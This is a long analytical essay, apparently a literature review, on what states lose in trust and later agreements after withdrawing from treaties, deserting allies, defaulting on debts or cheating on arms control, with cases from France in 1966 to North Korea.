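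Schmidt treats the allies' anger as evidence of a damaged relationship. Some of their conduct was plainly retaliation, but the demands on Germany's behalf could also have protected the allies, since a partner that had just expelled NATO's forces might be unwilling to help them in a crisis. Bohlen went further and changed his view of de Gaulle's earlier conduct, concluding that his proposals to reorganise the alliance, dating from 1958, had been a ruse. An ally that agreed would have had reason to doubt other French offers, even if it had lost nothing from the withdrawal.

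There is little evidence about how outsiders responded. Schmidt searched *The Japan Times* for March and April 1966 and found 46 articles that mentioned both France and NATO, but no statement on the crisis by a Japanese official. Two months of coverage in one newspaper is a weak measure of what a government believed. The Soviet ambassador in Paris said his country would be happy to sign an alliance or a non-aggression treaty with France, but Moscow would have gained from dividing NATO whether or not it trusted de Gaulle to keep such a treaty.

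Over the next three years, NATO members joined fewer multilateral treaties with France, compared with non-members. Their ratifications had returned to the earlier level by 1972, after de Gaulle left office in 1969 and died in 1970. Many allies had thought they could wait for de Gaulle to leave, as Brewster would expect if they blamed him rather than France. France seems to have been unusual, because Schmidt found that, across all the exits, members reduced their ratifications by about the same amount whether or not the exiting state changed its leader within the next six years.

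Other states also made use of France's isolation. Britain revived its bid to join the European Economic Community while France was estranged from the other five members. The United States used the same rift to help conclude the Kennedy Round of trade talks. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty went ahead without France, which did not join until 1992.

### Lawful exits and missing values

The notice given matched the treaty's terms in all but two of the 222 exits. In 2003, Britain gave four days' notice instead of the required three months when it left a European agreement on visas for refugees. China gave no notice when it left the International Rice Commission, though six months was required. The register does not record states as having left if they simply stopped complying.

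Schmidt argues that these omissions make the estimated effect too small, because the register leaves out the most offensive conduct and includes many exits that nobody minded. That is plausible for the injured parties, but the bias is harder to judge for non-members. Everyone knows about an announced withdrawal, whereas some governments would dispute the evidence of a secret breach. Those that believed the evidence would probably lose more trust in the violator than they would after a lawful exit. Non-members' lack of reaction to withdrawals therefore doesn't show that they would ignore cheating.

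Ratifications are also a crude measure of what a state loses, because a minor customs convention counts as much as a ban on nuclear tests. When one state stays out of a treaty with eighty others, the exiting state may hardly be affected, while the state that stays out gives up cooperation with all eighty. Distrust might show more clearly in bilateral agreements, where a government can refuse one partner without offending anyone else. Schmidt left those out because the register seldom shows which party ended an agreement. A loss of 7.9 per cent of ratifications could therefore represent far less or far more than 7.9 per cent of the value of a state's treaties.

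Some of the loss from a withdrawal falls on other countries. *Treaty withdrawal and the development of international law* (Schmidt, 2024) compares how often states reformed their treaties before and after an exit. Remaining members reformed the abandoned treaty more often, apparently to keep it working. But reforms became rarer in similar treaties with comparable memberships, where the quarrel made negotiation harder, and this decline outweighed the gain. The other members of those treaties also lose the reforms, so the missing reforms are only partly a penalty for the state that left, and no penalty if its government never wanted them.

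### Leaving international organisations

Leaving an organisation usually means giving up votes, meetings and influence as well as legal duties. *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (Inken von Borzyskowski and Felicity Vabulas, 2026) summarises their 2025 book, *Exit from International Organizations*, which records 387 withdrawals across 534 organisations from 1914 to 2022, or three to four a year. The number has not risen in recent years.

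They conclude that withdrawal damages a state's reputation as a reliable partner among other governments and investors. Their article for the political science site Good Authority, *Good to know exiting an international organization*, lists where the damage appears: perceptions of political risk, investor confidence, a state's chances of a temporary seat on the UN Security Council, and other countries' interest in signing treaties with it. Neither summary gives the size of these effects.

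Their conclusion is broader than Schmidt's, since many investors and Security Council voters have no stake in the organisation a state leaves. The two conclusions can be partly reconciled, because investors may sell a country's bonds when they expect it to lose customers after leaving a trade bloc, even if they trust its promises as much as before. Losing other governments' votes is closer to a reputational cost, though a government may also withhold its vote because it dislikes the state's policies.

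Any such cost is hard to isolate because of the kinds of states that withdraw. According to von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, their preferences have often diverged from those of the other members, and many are losing power. Partners might make fewer agreements with such states even if they had not withdrawn. Declining power is not a serious problem for Schmidt's main comparison, because members and non-members are dealing with the same state. Divergence from the members is more of a problem, because it could reduce cooperation with them more than with non-members. Schmidt found no fall in cooperation before withdrawal, which makes a gradual divergence unlikely, but a new government that abruptly changed course and left a treaty in its first months could produce the same results.

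Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas see most withdrawals as bargaining. By some counts, states carry out only about 10 per cent of their threats to leave. In 2018 Trump threatened to take the United States out of the Universal Postal Union, which sets the terms for international mail. He dropped the threat after obtaining lower costs. Partners who regard withdrawal as a negotiating tactic may resent it without concluding that the state is unreliable. They may even offer the state better terms.

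About half of the states that withdraw from an international organisation later rejoin it. The United States left UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, under Ronald Reagan and rejoined in 2003. It left again in 2018, rejoined in 2023, and announced in 2025 that it would leave for a third time at the end of 2026. Its earlier withdrawals did not prevent its return, but UNESCO had strong reasons to want a large contributor back, and membership is easy to restore because a member can do little damage by leaving again. A record of withdrawal would be more likely to count against a state seeking to rejoin an agreement that required its partners to disarm or invest heavily.

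Some governments respond to an exit by leaving too. After Britain left the UN Industrial Development Organization in 2012, eight other states left over the next five years. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas find that most exits don't lead to others, but that a powerful state's departure makes other states more likely to leave. Governments that follow a state out of an organisation are unlikely to punish it for leaving. Consistent with this, Schmidt's data show that cooperation fell less across all 572 unilateral exits than across the 222 first exits.

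### The American withdrawals of 2025 and 2026

Trump announced in January 2025, at the start of his second term, that the United States would again leave the Paris Agreement on climate change. On 7 January 2026 he announced withdrawals from 66 international bodies, and on 22 January the United States formally left the World Health Organization. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas had counted only 18 earlier American withdrawals from formal international organisations, with never more than two in a year.

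The United States broke fewer commitments than a list of 66 bodies suggests. Only six are formal organisations of states, including the International Tropical Timber Organization and the International Lead and Zinc Study Group. Most of the others are forums, funds and programmes. The list also includes the United Nations University, which the United States cannot leave because it has no member states. The government stayed in the UN itself, NATO and the World Bank, so the partners with the most to lose from American unreliability did not experience a withdrawal.

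These exits are also a poor test of a general reputation because some governments may have expected them. Trump had left the Paris Agreement before and had campaigned against such bodies for years. Governments that expected him to leave learned little when he did, and any loss of trust may have come earlier. Some may also expect a later president to rejoin, as happened with UNESCO.

Other countries have continued to cooperate with one another. The remaining members of the World Health Organization agreed on a pandemic treaty after the United States turned away from it. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas suggest that agreement might not have been possible if the United States had taken part, although the treaty's reach may be smaller and the organisation will have less money. Other states similarly went ahead without France in the 1960s. The pandemic treaty shows that the remaining members could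 do without the United States on one issue, but not that they trusted it less on others.

The political scientists Sabrina Arias and Lotem Bassan-Nygate surveyed Americans shortly before Trump's inauguration and surveyed some of them again after he announced the Paris withdrawal (*When Trump withdraws from global agreements, will the public follow?*, Good Authority, 2026). Support for the agreement among Republicans had fallen by 9.3 percentage points. Voters who follow their leader in this way will not punish him for giving up a commitment, which weakens the domestic pressure for compliance that Kim had in mind.

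Arias and Bassan-Nygate also ran an experiment in Argentina, where some respondents read about the American exit from the Paris Agreement and others read only background information about the agreement. Reading about the exit slightly reduced concern about the climate but had no meaningful effect on support for the agreement, international law or other international institutions. Argentina is a party to the agreement, so by Schmidt's account its citizens had more reason to resent the American decision than citizens of countries outside it. But the questions were about the value of international agreements, and respondents could still support those agreements while trusting the United States less.

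## What followed broken alliances, investment treaties and debts

Nearly all the withdrawals in Schmidt's data were lawful, but governments have also deserted allies, seized foreign companies and stopped paying their debts. Several groups of researchers have studied what such governments lost. Most of these breaches were public from the start, so they are an imperfect guide to secret cheating. In most of the studies, the measured loss is also in the same field as the broken promise, though the research on debt and trade is the main exception.

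### Violators and their later allies

A state that expects help from an ally may spend less on its own army. If the ally then fails to help, the state is worse off than if it had never signed the treaty, so it has good reason to examine a potential ally's record. Leeds (2003), in *Alliance Reliability in Times of War*, estimated that states fulfil their alliance commitments about 75 per cent of the time when a war triggers them, which leaves a fair number of violators to study.

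Gibler (2008), in *The Costs of Reneging*, found that leaders who had violated an alliance were less likely to form new alliances than leaders who had not. He also found that alliance reputations affect a state's military disputes, a related but separate area.

Crescenzi, Kathman and colleagues (2012), in *Reliability, Reputation, and Alliance Formation*, treated reputation as belonging to the state and assumed that the effect of old violations fades with time. Using alliance records from 1816 to 2000, they found that past violations affect a state's chances of forming new alliances. In their account, a government pays most attention to how a potential ally has treated states similar to its own. A small country would learn more from how a great power treated another small country than from how it treated another great power. A state's reputation therefore varies by type of partner, whereas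 Downs and Jones focused mainly on differences between kinds of agreement.

Whether partners should judge the leader or the state may depend on the political system. Leeds, Mattes and Vogel studied bilateral alliances from 1919 to 2001 and found that in non-democracies, a new leader with a different base of support made an opportunistic breach nearly four times as likely. They found no such effect in democracies. An ally of a dictatorship therefore has reason to reassess the state's reliability when such a leader takes power, while a democracy's record should remain informative after an election.

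Violators are less likely to form alliances, but they can still find new allies. Kimball and Alatassi (2009), in *Previous commitments & future promises*, examined 60 states that had belonged to alliances ending before 1950. Of the 18 states that had violated an alliance, 17 formed another after 1949, compared with 31 of the 42 with clean records. The sample is so small that the difference could be due to chance.

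Kimball and Alatassi present this as evidence against Gibler, but he claimed only that violations make new alliances less likely. A violator that found two allies instead of four would still count as a success in their table. Gibler's finding was also about leaders while they were in office, and many of the leaders responsible for violations before 1950 had lost power by the time their countries signed new alliances. Kimball and Alatassi's count is better evidence against the idea that a breach permanently shuts a state out of alliances.

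They also suggest that partners forgive states that couldn't help breaking their promises, for instance because they lacked the troops or their legislature refused consent. In *How International Reputation Matters*, LeVeck and Narang (2017) similarly find that violations in harder times count less against a state than those in easier times, as Guzman's model would predict.

Narang and LeVeck (2019), in *International reputation and alliance portfolios*, measured a state's unreliability by counting the bilateral alliances it had already violated. Their records contain 71 violations between 1919 and 1989. These include cases in which a state unilaterally declared an alliance over or broke off diplomatic relations, so some resemble an abrupt withdrawal more than a betrayal in battle. Kimball and Alatassi report that of the 66 alliances violated in the period they studied, only 15 were violated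 during a war.

In one part of Narang and LeVeck's analysis, a state held about 0.44 more bilateral alliances for each one it had violated. Active and powerful states have more alliances to break and more to offer the next partner, so this doesn't show that breaking promises attracts allies. When the researchers allowed for lasting differences between states, the estimate fell by about half and was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. This part of their data also included only states with at least one bilateral alliance in a given year, so it left out any violator that could not find a bilateral ally.

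### The price of another agreement

A partner that distrusts a state may still make an agreement with it, but on tougher terms. Suppose a government that used to borrow a billion dollars at 5 per cent interest has to pay 8 per cent after a default. It pays an extra $30 million a year, but the number of loans is unchanged. Schmidt's count of ratifications would likewise miss any stricter inspections that the exiting state had to accept to join a later treaty. In the formula for expected reputational cost, tougher terms are part of *r* and the extra burden is part of *V*, so a study that counts only agreements can underestimate both.

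According to Narang and LeVeck's summary of Michaela Mattes's *Reputation, Symmetry, and Alliance Design* (2012), states that later allied with an unreliable state wrote more precise treaties, linked them to other issues and included more arrangements for military cooperation, such as joint institutions. Precise wording leaves an ally fewer excuses for not helping when war comes. Joint institutions take time and money, and limit each member's freedom to act alone.

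If an alliance contains trade provisions, a state that deserts its partner also puts its trade at risk. After a breach in one field, partners may therefore tie their next agreement to cooperation in other fields. Leeds and Savun found that alliances linked to non-military cooperation tend to last longer, so this precaution may work, although states that get on well may also be more likely to add such provisions.

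These terms can also benefit the violator, since joint planning makes an alliance more effective in war and trade provisions may help both sides. The violator's loss is the difference between the terms it gets and those it would have got if it had kept its earlier commitments. It is also unclear whether distrust always leads to closer military ties. Leppo's doctoral dissertation, *Crafting Commitment*, surveyed South Korean citizens and found that an unreliable ally made them trust the agreement less and want less military integration. Integration makes it harder for an ally to leave, but increases the damage if the ally leaves anyway. Governments negotiating a new alliance may give more weight to the first effect, while citizens thinking about an existing one may worry more about the second.

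Narang and LeVeck studied another way to limit the damage, comparing a state's alliances to an investor's portfolio, in which several risky assets can be safer than one. If each potential ally has a 30 per cent chance of deserting, a state with only one is left alone 30 per cent of the time. A state with three is left alone less than 3 per cent of the time if their decisions are independent. But if the same regional crisis would drive all three away, the extra allies add no protection.

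They therefore expected unreliable states to end up more often in multilateral alliances than in bilateral ones. In 602 cases of a state entering a new offensive or defensive alliance, each past violation made the alliance about 4 per cent more likely to be multilateral, after accounting for the state's power, region, political system and recent military disputes. The relationship was statistically significant but modest, and adding past violations to the model raised the share of variation explained by only about one percentage point. Members' violation records were also less closely correlated in multilateral alliances than in bilateral ones, which fits the idea that states spread their risks.

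A multilateral alliance is less clearly a penalty, because spreading the risk protects the partners without necessarily making the violator worse off. Narang and LeVeck give the example of NATO's expansion. NATO's original members worried that Eastern European states would be unreliable, and admitted them only after several more dependable Western European countries had joined. But the new members had not broken a promise to NATO, and many countries would prefer a guarantee from the whole alliance to one from a single neighbour.

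The study also found that, within an alliance, members with more violations tend to be militarily stronger. Narang and LeVeck interpret this strength as a higher return that compensates partners for the risk, like the interest on junk bonds. A simpler explanation is that major powers violate alliances more often than minor ones, as Leeds found, so strength and a bad record would go together even if partners demanded no compensation. Narang and LeVeck also measured strength by a state's general military capabilities and whether it was a major power, neither of which shows how much it promised to contribute.

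Finally, states with an unreliable ally hold more alliances. A state has about 5 per cent more bilateral alliances for each additional violation by its least reliable bilateral ally. Narang and LeVeck urge caution, because a state with many allies is more likely to have at least one unreliable one. Even if states do form extra alliances to insure against an unreliable ally, they carry the burden of those alliances, and the unreliable ally may lose only some influence over those states.

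Breaking a treaty can hurt a state in ways that never appear in its own agreements. States that come to see the violator as a threat may rearm and form alliances against it. Blandford also counts the loss of informal cooperation as a harm. Some of these responses look more like self-defence or retaliation than lost trust.

### The breaches that never happen

All these studies start from promises that states broke, which creates a selection problem. They leave out the states that reputational costs deterred, because those cases appear in the records as ordinary compliance. Suppose that each of six states could gain 10 by deserting an ally, and that desertion would cost them 2, 4, 6, 15, 20 and 25, depending on how much they rely on others' trust. The first three desert and the other three stay loyal. A researcher who studies only the deserters finds an average cost of 4 and may conclude that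 reputation hardly matters. Across all six states, the average cost would have been 12, and reputation deterred half of them.

Leeds's results suggest that something like this happens with alliances. She found that non-democracies and major powers break their commitments more often, and argued that these states lose relatively little by doing so. Their partners have trouble punishing them and may have few better allies to turn to. If so, it is unsurprising that 17 of Kimball and Alatassi's 18 violators found allies again. A small democracy that broke a similar promise might have fared much worse.

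States can also avoid reputational costs by promising less. Chiba, Johnson and Leeds, in *Careful Commitments*, argue that democratic leaders expect high costs for breaking their word and so design alliances they expect to want to keep. A leader who refuses to promise automatic support in every war, for example, has fewer promises to break. In that case the fear of losing trust has shaped the treaty's terms, but a study of later violations would not detect this effect.

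Narang and LeVeck could control for a state's power and political system, but not for how much its government expected to lose from a violation, which they could not observe. The costs they found therefore probably understate what a typical state would suffer. They may be more accurate for powerful states, which are common among the violators.

### Backing down in a crisis

Researchers who study crises have argued about reputation for longer, but mostly about reputation for resolve. In *Calculating Credibility* (2005), Daryl Press asked whether leaders judge an adversary's threats by its past behaviour or by its present power and interests. His cases included German assessments of Britain and France before the Second World War, and the Cold War crises over Berlin and Cuba. He concluded that leaders judged threats mainly by the adversary's power and interests. For example, Britain's conduct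 over Czechoslovakia would have been only one piece of evidence for Hitler in deciding whether Britain could and would fight over Poland.

Alex Weisiger and Keren Yarhi-Milo replied in *Revisiting Reputation* (2015) that this method means looking for reputation too late. Others may never challenge a state known to stand firm, which leaves historians no crisis to study. They instead examined statistically which states faced new disputes, and found that those that had backed down were more likely to be challenged. Studying the absence of disputes as well as their outcomes helps to reduce this selection problem.

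Their evidence makes it harder to dismiss reputation altogether, but it is of little help in judging what a state loses by breaking a treaty. Past behaviour may matter more to a treaty partner than to a challenger trying to judge whether its opponent will fight. The challenger can often see the opponent's army and guess how much the disputed territory matters, whereas the treaty partner has to judge whether a government will keep a promise for years, perhaps in places the partner can't inspect. The partner can also refuse to sign or insist on different terms, which the target of a threat can't do.

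A state that stays out of an ally's war both breaks its word and declines to fight. Most violations in the period Kimball and Alatassi studied happened outside war, so later partners were often reacting to something closer to a broken treaty than to a refusal to fight. War on the Rocks' *What American Credibility Myth?* similarly argues that the debate over threats has been too narrow, and points out that states that uphold their alliances are more sought after and get better terms.

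### Investors after a dispute

In a bilateral investment treaty, two governments promise to protect each other's investors, for example from having their property seized without compensation. An investor who believes the host government has broken the treaty can usually take that government to international arbitration. Many of these cases go to the International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes, which is part of the World Bank Group.

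In *Contingent Credibility* (2011), Todd Allee and Clint Peinhardt compared foreign direct investment in countries that had faced cases at the International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID) with investment in countries that had not. They found that signing investment treaties increased foreign investment only if a country was not later challenged at ICSID. Countries lost investment when an investor brought a case, and lost more if the tribunal ruled against them.

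The larger fall after a defeat fits the idea that investors learn from the ruling, because a complaint may be weak but arbitrators have heard both sides before they rule. But the governments that lose may also be the ones whose conduct was most alarming before any ruling. Investors in the country would have known about a seized mine, for example, long before the tribunal ruled.

Retaliation is a less likely explanation here than in diplomacy. An investor from a country with no part in the dispute has nothing to avenge and no good reason to give up a profitable project in protest. If such investors stay away, they probably expect to be treated badly or to make less money, like the bankers in Cole and Kehoe's model. Investors from many countries and industries can be put off, but their absence doesn't show that the government's trade or security partners trust it less.

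An economic crisis can cause both an investment dispute and a fall in investment. During its crisis of 2001 and 2002, Argentina defaulted on its debt, ended the peso's fixed link to the dollar and froze the prices that privatised utilities could charge. Foreign companies brought dozens of cases. A manufacturer deciding whether to build a factory there would have worried about the recession and the currency even if Argentina had kept every investment treaty. Comparing investment before and after such a dispute would therefore exaggerate the reputational cost, whereas the selection problem makes it look too small.

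A later study, *Do Investor–State Disputes (Still) Harm FDI?* (2022) by Andrew Kerner and Krzysztof Pelc, found little evidence that newer disputes still reduced foreign investment. Early claims were more often about outright seizures, while many later ones challenged regulations or taxes, and wealthy democracies increasingly had to defend themselves too. Investors learn much less about a government from a lawsuit over an environmental rule than from its takeover of an oil field.

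This pattern suggests that the reputational damage from a legal accusation varies. As claims become more common, investors may also learn less from each one about how the accused government differs from others. Allee and Peinhardt's results could therefore be correct for an earlier period but a poor guide to the present.

### Lenders and lost trade

Lenders can express distrust unusually directly, by charging more interest. Michael Tomz studied their decisions across three centuries in *Reputation and International Cooperation* (2007). In his account, lenders learn about a government from the circumstances in which it pays or defaults. Some governments pay even in hard times, others pay only in good times, and the worst default even when they could easily pay.

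A government that defaults during a world depression shows that it doesn't belong to the first group, but it may still belong to the second. One that defaults during a boom looks like a member of the third. A government can also improve its reputation by paying when lenders expected it to default. Tomz found that lenders charged new borrowers more than established ones, and gave them better terms as they built up a record of repayment. LeVeck and Narang make a similar distinction between harder and easier times, although the promises and observers they consider are quite different.

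Tomz thought that reputation explained debt repayment better than the threat of military force or trade sanctions did. His argument requires only that lenders charge defaulters more or refuse to lend to them, not that a defaulter's military allies or environmental partners change their opinion of it. It therefore supports a strong reputational effect within lending but leaves open whether the damage spreads to other kinds of agreement.

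In *One reason countries pay their debts* (2005), Andrew Rose looked for damage outside lending, using fifty years of trade among more than 150 trading partners. He used a gravity model, which predicts trade between two countries from such things as the size of their economies and the distance between them. He then tested whether trade was lower than expected after debts were rescheduled through the Paris Club, a group of creditor governments.

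Trade between the debtor and its creditors was about 8 per cent lower each year for around fifteen years. Without discounting, the total reduction is slightly more than a full year's trade with those countries. If breaking the debt contract caused the whole reduction, default would be very expensive in a field that the contract did not cover.

Rose suggested two explanations. Creditors might restrict trade to deter default, which would be a form of linkage or retaliation, or trade credit might become scarce. Exporters often need short-term loans while their goods are at sea, and a bank that has just lost money on a government's bonds may be reluctant to lend to companies in the same country. In that case, lenders' distrust would damage trade even if other governments still trusted the country's promises on tariffs.

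The recession that often accompanies a default is another possible cause. Families and companies with less money buy fewer imports, and a country with a collapsing currency can't easily pay for foreign machinery. Rose's model controls for the size of the economy and International Monetary Fund lending programmes, but these controls may not capture a banking panic or factory closures. Fifteen years is a long time for a recession to depress trade, though countries that reschedule once often have further financial trouble.

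Comparing a defaulting state's trade with its creditors to its trade with other countries helps to separate these explanations. If creditors are punishing the debtor, trade should fall most with them. A recession, or a loss of trust shared by all partners, should reduce trade more broadly. José Vicente Martinez and Guido Sandleris made this comparison in *Is it punishment?* (2011). They confirmed that trade falls after default but did not find that it falls more with creditor countries, which is evidence against deliberate trade sanctions. The comparison doesn't show whether distrust or the economic crisis caused the fall.

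Eduardo Borensztein and Ugo Panizza found in *Do Sovereign Defaults Hurt Exporters?* (2010) that default particularly harmed industries that depended heavily on exports, but not for long. If a recession at home were the only cause, exporters should suffer less than companies that sell to local customers, and a cheaper currency might even help them. The harm to exporters is therefore a reason to suspect a shortage of trade credit. But its short duration is hard to reconcile with the fifteen-year effect that Rose found, and neither result shows that breaking a debt contract makes partners doubt that the state will keep a trade agreement.

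Defaults not caused by an economic crisis would make a better test. Tomz and Mark Wright found in *Do Countries Default in "Bad Times"?* (2007) that the link between default and low output was surprisingly weak, and that some governments had defaulted while their economies were doing well. If trade with both creditors and other countries still fell after those defaults, a recession would be a less convincing explanation. Researchers would still have to separate the effect of changed beliefs about the government from the effect of a shortage of credit for its exporters.

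The sizes in the table are not directly comparable, because some studies count agreements and others measure money or describe terms.

| Study | Promise broken | Area affected | Size or direction of effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gibler | Alliance | Alliances and military disputes | Lower chance of new alliances |
| Kimball and Alatassi | Alliance | Alliances | 17 of 18 violators found new allies, against 31 of 42 others |
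| Mattes | Alliance | Terms of later alliances, including links to other issues | More precise and demanding treaties |
| Narang and LeVeck | Alliance | Form of later alliances | About 4% more likely to be multilateral for each past violation |
| Allee and Peinhardt | Investment treaty | Foreign investment | A fall after a case, and a larger one after a defeat |
| Kerner and Pelc | Investment treaty (alleged) | Foreign investment | Little effect from newer disputes |
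| Tomz | Debt | Lending | Worse terms or no credit, depending on the circumstances of default |
| Rose | Debt | Trade with creditors | About 8% lower each year for around 15 years |
| Martinez and Sandleris | Debt | Trade | A fall, but no larger with creditors |
| Borensztein and Panizza | Debt | Exporting industries | A short-lived fall |

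## What happened after arms control cheating was found

According to Roberts, Fred Iklé doubted that foreign anger over a broken arms control treaty would quickly lead to political or military changes that hurt the violator, partly because public memory "is so short". He also doubted that the injured country would persist in responding, since its government might care more about its long-term policies than about answering a past breach. He thought sanctions would affect a cautious violator more than an adventurous one.

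Roberts returned to these doubts forty years later. By 2001 many treaties had specialised inspectorates and review conferences, which Iklé had not foreseen, and these bodies could keep pursuing an accusation after the public had lost interest. But Roberts thought Iraq showed that memories were still short. After the Gulf War of 1991, the Security Council agreed that Iraq must give up its unconventional weapons. *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* (Koch, Scheber and Guthe, 2018) reports that within a few years several members wanted normal and profitable relations with Iraq again. A government could want to trade with Iraq without trusting Saddam Hussein any more than before.

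Between 1961 and 2001 the United States joined more than thirty arms control measures, although it had accused the Soviet Union of breaking several of them. Roberts infers that American presidents did not think the violations, even taken together, were serious enough to stop negotiating. This suggests that violations seldom shut a state out of later treaties, though distrust may still have changed the terms. Three well-known violations show in more detail who reacted and why.

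### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 barred the United States and the Soviet Union from defending their whole territories against missiles, so that each would remain open to retaliation and neither would gain by striking first. The treaty also required new early-warning radars to be on the edge of a country and face outward, to limit their use in guiding interceptors. These radars took five to seven years to build and were too big to hide, so if one side built a forbidden one, the other would have early notice of a forbidden defence.

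In July 1983 American intelligence found a radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, more than 700 kilometres from the nearest border and facing northeast. The Soviet government said it was for tracking objects in space, but even critics of the Reagan administration's compliance policy found this unconvincing. Former Soviet officials later said that the radar was meant to fill a gap in early warning, and that permafrost would have made a lawful site at Norilsk expensive.

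These officials also said that Moscow had known the site would violate the treaty. According to Koch and colleagues, the Soviet government expected the Americans to discover the radar quickly and accept it as a minor technical breach. Moscow had considered the likely reaction, as deterrence requires, but expected it to be mild.

The United States publicised the accusation widely. A report to Congress in January 1984 called the radar "almost certainly" a violation, and the next report, in February 1985, dropped the qualification. American officials briefed allies in Europe and East Asia, as well as Australia and China. NATO allies agreed that the radar was illegal but were unimpressed by American warnings that the Soviet Union might be preparing a nationwide missile defence. Koch and colleagues think it extremely doubtful that the allies would have demanded the radar's removal for six years,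 as the United States did, if they had been parties to the treaty. The allies knew about the breach and believed the evidence, so any weakness in their response arose later, between accepting that a breach had occurred and penalising it.

The American threats concerned other agreements. In March 1987 President Reagan told Congress that compliance with past arms control commitments was "an essential prerequisite" for new ones. In another report on 2 December, his administration accused the Soviet Union of a further breach of the ABM Treaty, for moving radar equipment to a forbidden location. Six days later Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which eliminated a whole class of missiles.

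In August 1988 the United States announced a narrower condition. It said it could not conclude a treaty on strategic arms (START) or an agreement on missile defence and space weapons as long as the radar existed. The threat did not cover trade, and later that year the two governments extended their agreement on American grain sales.

Gorbachev first offered to stop work on the radar if the United States stopped work on two of its own, in Greenland and Britain. He later proposed turning the site into an international space centre. In September 1989 he promised President George H. W. Bush to dismantle the radar without conditions, and the following month his foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, publicly called it a "clear violation". By February 1990 the White House had privately decided not to delay a finished START treaty, provided that the Soviet Union accepted American requirements for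 dismantling the radar and made reasonable progress. Bush and Gorbachev signed START in July 1991, while the dismantling was still going on.

This looks more like linkage than lost trust. A government that feared another secret breach would have wanted better inspections in START. The United States may have wanted those too, but the condition it announced was the removal of a radar that START did not cover, and it relaxed that condition once removal was assured. Distrust may also have played a part, since a government protecting itself would have been cautious about strategic weapons, where another broken promise would have hurt the United States most.

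Retaliation for the radar is harder to find. In May 1986 Reagan stopped observing the limits of SALT II, an unratified treaty on strategic weapons, and ordered faster work on an advanced cruise missile. But he was responding to Soviet violations in general rather than to the radar specifically, and he still promised restraint as long as the threat did not grow.

The Soviet leaders' excuse seems to have done them little further harm. Shevardnadze blamed the military and claimed that the political leadership had needed four years to learn the truth. Koch and colleagues do not find this credible. The Politburo had approved the radar, American presidents had been complaining about it publicly since before Gorbachev took office, and Shevardnadze had signed a memorandum in November 1987 on how to negotiate about it. American officials may not have known of the memorandum, but they had reason to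 doubt his account and signed START anyway. They may have cared more about whether Gorbachev's government would tear down the radar than about whether it was honest.

Koch and colleagues credit the outcome to American persistence, along with Gorbachev's wish for closer relations with the West. They work for the National Institute for Public Policy, a think tank that takes a hard line on arms control, and they recommend persistence as a policy. Gorbachev's wish plays a large part in their own evidence, because the Soviet Union had ignored the same complaints before he took office and gave way when it had more to gain from agreement. The Soviet Union lost the money it had spent on the radar site and faced years of argument. The radar may also have delayed START somewhat, although disputes over missile defence and other weapons held up that treaty too.

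### Soviet biological weapons

A much graver violation attracted less public attention. The Soviet Union sponsored the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 with the United States and Britain. The convention banned developing or producing such weapons, but the Soviet Union then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of the programme's institutes in Leningrad, defected to Britain and described the programme.

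The Reagan administration had publicly accused the Soviet Union of breaking the convention years earlier, but its discredited "Yellow Rain" charges had made such claims easier to dismiss. London and Washington now had more credible evidence from a witness, but they kept it quiet. Their ambassadors complained privately in Moscow in May 1990. Bush raised the matter with Gorbachev at Camp David in June, and Margaret Thatcher did the same in Moscow a few days later.

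The day before his private talk with Gorbachev, Bush had signed agreements with him on trade and on destroying chemical weapons. By Downs and Jones's reasoning, doubts about Soviet compliance on biological weapons should have spread especially to the chemical agreement, because both kinds of weapon are easy to hide in civilian industry. That November, the two leaders signed a treaty limiting conventional forces in Europe with the other members of NATO and the Warsaw Pact, and the following summer they signed START.

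British and American leaders had strong reasons to keep the cheating quiet. They wanted Gorbachev to stay in power, accept a united Germany within NATO and withdraw his troops from Eastern Europe. A public scandal could have strengthened his opponents at home and turned the American Senate against every treaty he had signed. Publicity might also have made it harder to get inspectors into the laboratories, four of which British and American experts visited in January 1991. This suggests that the two governments thought they would lose more than Moscow would if distrust spread to other agreements.

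Bush and Thatcher may well have trusted Gorbachev less after hearing Pasechnik's account, but they still made agreements with him, perhaps relying more on inspections than on his word. Most other governments could not react because they had not seen the evidence.

Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme in 1992, and the United States, Britain and Russia then set up mutual visits to bring Russia into full compliance. Publicity did not stop other agreements either. In January 1993 Bush and Yeltsin signed a second START treaty, and Russia and the United States joined more than a hundred other states in signing a global ban on chemical weapons. By then the Soviet Union no longer existed and Yeltsin could blame the violation on its leaders. But many of the same scientists and officers were still in their posts, and Roberts notes that doubts about Russia's compliance remained in 2001.

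### North Korea after the Agreed Framework

North Korea had already broken its nuclear commitments when it obtained the Agreed Framework from the United States in 1994. In 1992, inspectors had found discrepancies in its plutonium declarations. Under the new agreement, it would freeze its plutonium programme in return for two power reactors and regular deliveries of fuel oil. According to Roberts, the chief American negotiator, Robert Gallucci, thought the prospect of sanctions had helped persuade North Korea's leaders. The earlier breach therefore led to pressure and then to a new agreement with considerable rewards.

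In October 2002, American officials said that North Korea had admitted to a secret programme to enrich uranium. North Korea denied making the admission and complained that the promised reactors were years behind schedule. The oil deliveries stopped, and within a few months North Korea had expelled the inspectors, restarted its reactor and announced that it was leaving the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Every government in the region knew of the accusation, although some doubted how far the uranium programme had progressed.

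South Korea had more reason than most to feel betrayed, because the North had promised it in 1992 that neither would possess nuclear weapons or enrich uranium. The South still went ahead with a joint industrial park at Kaesong, just inside North Korea. Building began in June 2003, and factories were producing goods by the end of 2004. China signed a treaty with North Korea in March 2005 to protect each other's investors. Japan's prime minister went to Pyongyang in 2004 and promised food aid while negotiating over the families of Japanese citizens North Korea had abducted.

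These governments had their own reasons for dealing with Pyongyang, including fear that the state might collapse, and the deals don't prove that they trusted it. A South Korean company could limit its risk by investing only what it could afford to lose or by getting insurance from its own government. But nuclear cheating did not stop North Korea from reaching agreements on other matters. North Korea also had little access to credit left to lose, since Western banks had largely stopped lending to it after it defaulted on its debts in the 1970s and 1980s.

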